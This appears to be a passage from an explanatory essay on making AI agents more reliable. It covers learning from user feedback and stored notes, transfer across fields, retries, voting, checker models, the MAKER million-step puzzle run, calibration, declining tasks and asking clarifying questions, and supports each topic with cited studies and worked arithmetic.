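Real work includes the odd requests and messy files that invented tasks leave out. A developer can record what users ask for, which results they accept and what they correct, then reward the agent for work that people keep. In 2025, the coding company Cursor trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. But the new version served the same programmers in the same product, so the result doesn't show whether this training helps with new kinds of work.

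Agents also have the fewest records of the tasks they most need to learn. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 published tools for agents and found that 67% were for software development and IT, or about 90% when weighted by downloads. People also give an agent the tasks they expect it to complete, so an agent that is bad at customs work will collect few records of it and will not improve. A user's acceptance is an unreliable grade too, because the user may not notice that a result is wrong.

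### Learning during the job

An agent can also learn after training ends. In the simplest method, it writes notes to a file and reads them before the next task, without changing the model's weights. The shop owner's agent might record that the baker is paid in cash. No training set could have contained that fact, so learning after training is the only one of the four responses that deals with missing context.

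Agent Workflow Memory, a 2024 method, turns an agent's past successes on websites into short procedures it can reuse. Its advantage over comparable agents grew from 8.9 to 14.0 percentage points as the test tasks became less like the earlier ones.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive worlds in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. With a harness that also preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, at a lower cost. GPT-6 Astra can learn some unfamiliar environments almost perfectly, provided it doesn't lose what it has worked out. However, these worlds respond to every action immediately. An agent that files a tax return may wait a year for the tax office to reject it, and can't learn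 from the mistake until then.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. If the agent wrongly records that the hotel's bills always match the card payment on the 14th, an occasional error becomes one that recurs every month. Notes about one shop may also mislead the agent when it works for another.

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) watched engineers use an agent at a company that programs industrial robots. The work involved specialised languages that each robot manufacturer defines for itself. Results improved over time, as the company adapted the agent to the field and the engineers learned how to use it. Experience with AI mattered more for success than experience with robots. Some of an agent's apparent improvement at a new job may therefore come from people learning to manage it.

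### Does broad training produce general competence?

One view is that an agent trained in enough different environments learns skills that work everywhere, such as reading instructions, exploring an unknown program and checking a result, so new fields would need little training of their own. The ARC-AGI-3 score supports this view, as does METR's data showing that computer-use skills grew about as fast as software skills, though from a much lower level. Todd similarly expects skills from checkable tasks to carry over to other work.

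Others expect each field to need its own data and feedback. Sun and colleagues observe that progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a widely used test with checkable answers, which suggests that developers' attention matters as well as general ability. Luan hopes for a recipe that could train an agent on any task, but this too would involve a training run for each one. Scores are still very uneven. On Snorkel AI's leaderboards, GPT-6 Astra completes 68.1% of scientific computing tasks but only 15.8% of tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets. OpenAI found a similar spread between types of research work within the company.

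Scores that rise together across fields can't settle the debate, because they could come from better general ability or from a developer buying training data in every field at once. Fields with less commercial appeal are more informative, since developers have less reason to train agents on them. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) leave government, real estate and insurance out of their benchmark because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few other sectors. If developers also neglect those three fields in training and agents improve at them anyway, that would be evidence for general competence.

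A direct experiment would train copies of one model on 10, 20 and 40 fields, with the same total number of attempts, and test each copy on ten other fields. The table gives invented success rates on those ten fields under each view.

| Fields in training | If competence is general | If each field needs its own data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 55% | 42% |
| 40 | 70% | 44% |

The developer would then train the model on a few tasks from each withheld field. A sudden jump in performance would support the second view, especially if training in one field did not improve performance in the other nine. Only developers can run this experiment at full scale, because only they control which tasks their models are trained on.

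How well an agent's training transfers probably depends on what is new about the task. The skill of navigating a new program seems to transfer, judging by ARC-AGI-3 and the rise in computer-use scores. Professional judgement seems to transfer less well, since misunderstanding the work caused most of the failures that the Berkeley team examined. Facts about a particular shop can't transfer, so even an agent with perfectly general skills would have to look them up or ask the owner.

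## Checking, retrying and asking for help during the work

An agent that fails one task in ten can be part of a system that fails less often. The harness can run the model again, compare several attempts, have another model check the result, or pass a doubtful task to a person. None of this requires more training, but it works only if the system can identify which attempts are likely to be wrong.

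### Trying again

Suppose the shop owner's agent gets the accounts right 90% of the time and its attempts are independent. If the harness could detect every failure and start again, one retry would raise the success rate to 99%, and a second to 99.9%.

In practice, retries add less, because some failures go unnoticed and the agent can't undo others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, a check detects 90% of failures, and the agent can undo 80% of the failures detected. Then 72% of failures lead to a new attempt, and the other 28% are final. Even with unlimited retries, the success rate can't exceed 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.28), or about 97%.

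A retry can cause a new error. If the bank accepts a payment but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again may pay the supplier twice. Engineers can reduce such risks by having the agent work on copies and write drafts, and by giving each payment a unique reference so that the bank can reject a duplicate. The agent then takes irreversible actions last, after any checks.

Retries also don't help on a task that the agent never gets right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B, a small older model with an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. GPT-6 Astra's failures on ShellBench also tend to recur on the same tasks.

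### Voting

If nothing shows directly whether an attempt failed, the harness can run several and take the most common answer. With three independent attempts that are each right 90% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If each attempt is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote over three attempts would cut the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%. But if all three attempts always share the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 90% of the time and uses three times as much compute. Voting can also lower accuracy. If independent attempts are each right only 40% of the time and the wrong ones agree, a majority vote over three is right 35% of the time.

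GPT-6 Astra would gain very little on ShellBench from voting, which means attempting each task three times and taking the most common result. At least two of the three attempts succeeded in about 63.6% of groups, while single attempts succeeded 62.5% of the time. If the agent had had the same 62.5% chance on every task, the figure for groups would have been 68.4%. Even the small gain requires a program that can tell which results agree, which is difficult for letters or travel plans because they can be good in different ways.

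Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

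Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a system that outputs one of its models' answers can't be right when all the models are wrong. If they are all wrong on a share β of questions, the system's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. In a test of 67 models, all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so β was 5.2% and no vote could have scored above 94.8%. Because this estimate is based on only 17 shared failures, the true β could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

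Comparing models two at a time doesn't reveal this limit, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. The share that all three get wrong could be anything from zero to a quarter. A developer has to measure that share on questions with known answers.

Majority voting can at most double a model's error rate, because a majority is wrong only if at least half the votes are wrong. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that majority voting cut one model's accuracy at a mathematical checking task from 76% to 32%. Doubling the model's 24% error rate would lower its accuracy only to about 53%, so something besides voting must have changed, perhaps the way the model sampled its answers. The paper's general warning about voting is still right, because voting averages out random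 errors but reinforces consistent ones.

### A separate checker

The harness can also have a checker, such as a test program or a second model, accept or reject each attempt, and retry until it accepts one. As in the grader formula, p is the agent's success rate, and s and f are the shares of good and bad results that the checker accepts. The checker accepts an attempt with probability A = ps + (1 − p)f. With up to N independent attempts at a task, Iyengar's formula gives

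success rate = (ps / A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted results that are good, and retries don't change it. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one result, which approaches 1 as N grows. The system's success rate therefore can't exceed the first factor. The table shows this limit for a checker that accepts 95% of good results.

| Agent's own success rate | Checker accepts 5% of bad results | Accepts 20% | Accepts 50% |
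|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 67% | 45% |
| 60% | 97% | 88% | 74% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 94.5% |

To bring the 90% agent up to 99.9%, the checker would have to let through fewer than one bad result in 100.

If an agent can't do a task, any result the checker accepts is wrong. When the checker accepts 5% of bad results, the chance of delivering one is 5% with a single attempt, but 40% if the agent can retry until it has made ten. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this effect in older coding models. When wrong answers were penalized, more attempts soon brought smaller gains and then losses, because the easy problems were solved early and the hard ones produced false acceptances. A harness should therefore stop after a few rejections and report that the task failed.

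The checker may also share the agent's blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same statements. If the two models wrongly accept shares e₁ and e₂ of false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false statement with probability

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

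If one model is wrong 10% of the time and a second is wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong at once 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent. This rises to 2.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to 5% if the first model is wrong whenever the second is.

Choosing a checker from another developer, a common precaution, made little difference in this study of 15 open-weight models. The accuracy of each model mattered more than its family. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). However, the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second way of reading the same activity, it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

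Adding judges can also make accepted results less trustworthy. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Suppose each judge accepts good results 90% of the time, accepts the most convincing 40% of bad results 80% of the time, and never accepts the other bad results. A single judge accepts 32% of bad results. A majority vote of three accepts 36%, while acceptance of good results rises from 90% to 97%. The acceptance rate rises proportionally more for bad results than for good ones, so an accepted result is slightly less likely to be good.

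Some of a checker's errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. The test misses a model that accepts only the false statement, because its answers are consistent.

The best mix of attempts and checks depends on the agent, the checker and the budget. Iyengar's planning method estimates the agent's and checker's error rates from a small set of graded attempts, then chooses how to use the budget on new tasks. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

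### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to single steps instead of whole tasks. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

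For each move, the system sent a separate request to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. The request contained the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system put into the next request. Each request left out the rest of the history, so a long record of moves couldn't degrade the model's answers.

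In a trial, the model got about 0.22% of moves wrong, or one in 450. At that rate, a run without any correction would have an even chance of failing within 315 moves, and about a one in 10^1003 chance of finishing the puzzle.

To correct errors, MAKER kept requesting answers to the same step until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

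p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 450 steps | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 206,000 steps | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 93 million steps | 98.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so at the same error rate a lead of four would give a 98% chance of completing a billion steps.

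A lead of three votes takes at least three requests per step, or more than three million in total, at a projected cost of about $3,500. OpenAI's o3-mini made slightly fewer errors but would have cost $9,400. GPT-4.1 nano, the cheapest per token of the proprietary models in the comparison, got 36% of steps wrong, so it would have needed a lead of 29 votes and cost $41,900.

MAKER also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. About one in ten very long answers was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. But the two rules together reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Shared errors of this kind are the main threat to a vote.

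Some shared errors remained, and one step took 18 votes before the right answer won. In the published samples of wrong answers for that step, the model treated disk 14 as the top disk in a stack because it was listed first, although the list ran from bottom to top.

### Where voting on steps breaks down

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The request included the strategy, so the model didn't have to plan. Each step had one right answer, short enough for a program to compare votes exactly. The votes came before each move, so there was nothing to undo. Errors were also close to independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model got no step wrong both times.

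Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models could carry out a very long plan.

Matching 40 receipts to payments has some of the same features. The answer for each receipt is a single payment, so a vote among several attempts would remove occasional slips. But if the model tends not to convert the hotel bill from euros, most votes on that receipt will be wrong in the same way. An analysis of whether to open a second shop has neither a known list of steps nor short answers to compare.

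Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at a less regular task, multiplication, in which the models also had to divide the problem into parts. The system solved every five-digit by five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. In *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant, the company behind MAKER, names planning and idea generation as the next step.

A few hard steps in a puzzle were enough to make plain voting fail. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested several models on Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces must swap places along a line. The models again received the strategy. The table shows the share of GPT-5.2's runs that were perfect.

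| Pieces on each side | Moves | One step at a time | With voting (lead of three) | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The model was almost always right on most steps, but with 15 pieces it was wrong more than half the time on a few. If the model is right 40% of the time on a step and its wrong answers agree, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 2%. One such step can ruin a run, which is why voting worked for 14 and 16 pieces but never for 15.

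When the votes on a step disagree, LEAD has the model play out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, then takes votes from the moves in these longer sequences. Looking ahead helps because a bad move may lead to a contradiction that the model detects. But LEAD accepts a unanimous first vote without looking ahead, so it can't catch a step that the model gets wrong every time. Different models often got different steps wrong, which suggests that mixing models could help more here than it did with the legal questions.

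### Declining some of the tasks

An agent can also make its results more reliable by declining tasks it is likely to fail. Coverage is the share of tasks it accepts, and the failure rate on those tasks is what matters to the user.

Suppose an agent would fail 100 of 1,000 tasks if it attempted them all. It declines 200 and fails 16 of the 800 it accepts, so its coverage is 80% and its failure rate on accepted tasks is 2% instead of 10%. The 200 declined tasks must include 84 that it would have failed and 116 that it would have completed. If it had declined 200 tasks at random, it would have failed about 80 of the remaining 800, which is still 10%.

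Declining the 200 tasks can be worthwhile even though it gives up 116 good results. If a success is worth $100 and an unnoticed failure costs $2,000, accepting everything loses an average of $110 per task, while declining those 200 earns an average of $46 per task offered. This assumes that declining costs nothing, but in practice somebody has to do the 200 tasks another way.

### Knowing which tasks will fail

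An agent's stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches the agent's success rate on average. For example, the agent should complete 90% of the tasks it says it has a 90% chance of completing. Discrimination is the agent's ability to give higher confidence to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail.

An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and states 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which tasks to decline. Another agent might state 40% before every success and 30% before every failure. Its calibration is terrible, yet declining every task rated below 35% would remove all the failures. Developers can correct poor calibration by rescaling the numbers, but rescaling keeps the tasks in the same order, so it doesn't help separate successes from failures.

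On the Princeton study's scale for discrimination, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows what an agent with a 90% success rate gains by declining the 20% of tasks it is least confident about, assuming the confidence scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

| Discrimination | Failure rate on accepted tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 10% |
| 0.62 | 8.5% |
| 0.75 | 6.3% |
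| 0.93 | 2% |

Agents have scored far below 0.93, and the best score in the Princeton study was 0.75. In that study, calibration improved in recent models while discrimination stagnated, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict success on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The same model wrote each solution and judged its chances of success before the work, at three points during it, or after reading the finished code.

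| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code didn't help agents tell successes from failures, and may have made them worse at it, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. One agent gave itself a 45% chance of success before starting because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. Confidence usually fell during the work, but by about the same amount whether the agent went on to succeed or fail.

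Asking the models to look for bugs instead of confirming that the code was correct reduced overconfidence in all three. GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence fell equally on good and bad solutions, so simple rescaling would have worked better. The other two models' confidence fell more on bad solutions, which raised discrimination to 0.57 and 0.64, though chance could explain those gains.

These results may understate how well agents judge their own work. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, so faulty tests may have rejected some good code that the agents were right to be confident in. The models tested are also about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

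### Asking when instructions are unclear

Sometimes the agent has the skill for a task but lacks a fact that the user could supply in a sentence. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents find such facts. The researchers built 100 software projects from real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000, and left important requirements out of the initial request. The agent questioned a simulated client, decided when to stop asking, and then wrote the software without further help. A project counted as a success only if it passed every test.

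| Model | No questions | Questions first | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped a lot, but the agents stopped too early. Across nine models, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, on average, had been fully explained when the agents ended the conversation. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate when agents could ask questions, at 67%. The agents may have missed some requirements because they were told to ask focused questions and not to open with a general questionnaire. They were also told to clarify anything missing, so the test doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted.

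Luna and Flash did worse when they could alternate between questions and coding than when they asked first, with success rates falling to 26% and 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. They tested only these two models, both among the weaker ones, so stronger agents may cope better.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents often fail to ask necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. An older method, ClarifyGPT, generates several programs from the same request and asks about the points where their behavior differs. This uses disagreement better than a vote would, because a vote on an ambiguous request picks the most common guess. But ClarifyGPT also asks many unnecessary questions.

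Training can help an agent recognise when to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. The share of an agent's questions that are needless depends on how often instructions are vague. Suppose an agent asks for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and 18% of clear ones. If one instruction in ten is vague, it will ask 86 useful questions and 162 needless ones over 1,000 tasks.

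*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks with missing details, agents' performance often levelled off or declined as they asked more questions, partly because the extra answers filled the context with irrelevant information. *LHAW* (2026), a method for testing agents on long tasks with missing information, therefore marks agents down for repeating a question, asking about something the task already states, or asking three or more questions that bring little improvement.

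A question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than c/(V + L), where c is the cost of the interruption, V the value of a success and L the cost of a failure. If an interruption costs the shop owner $5, a success is worth $100 and a failure costs $2,000, the question has to raise the chance of success by only about a quarter of a percentage point. For a small job where V and L are each $10, the question has to raise the chance by 25 percentage points. The cost c also depends on when the agent asks. A question at the start may take the owner a minute to answer, but if the agent stops to ask at midnight, the job waits until morning.
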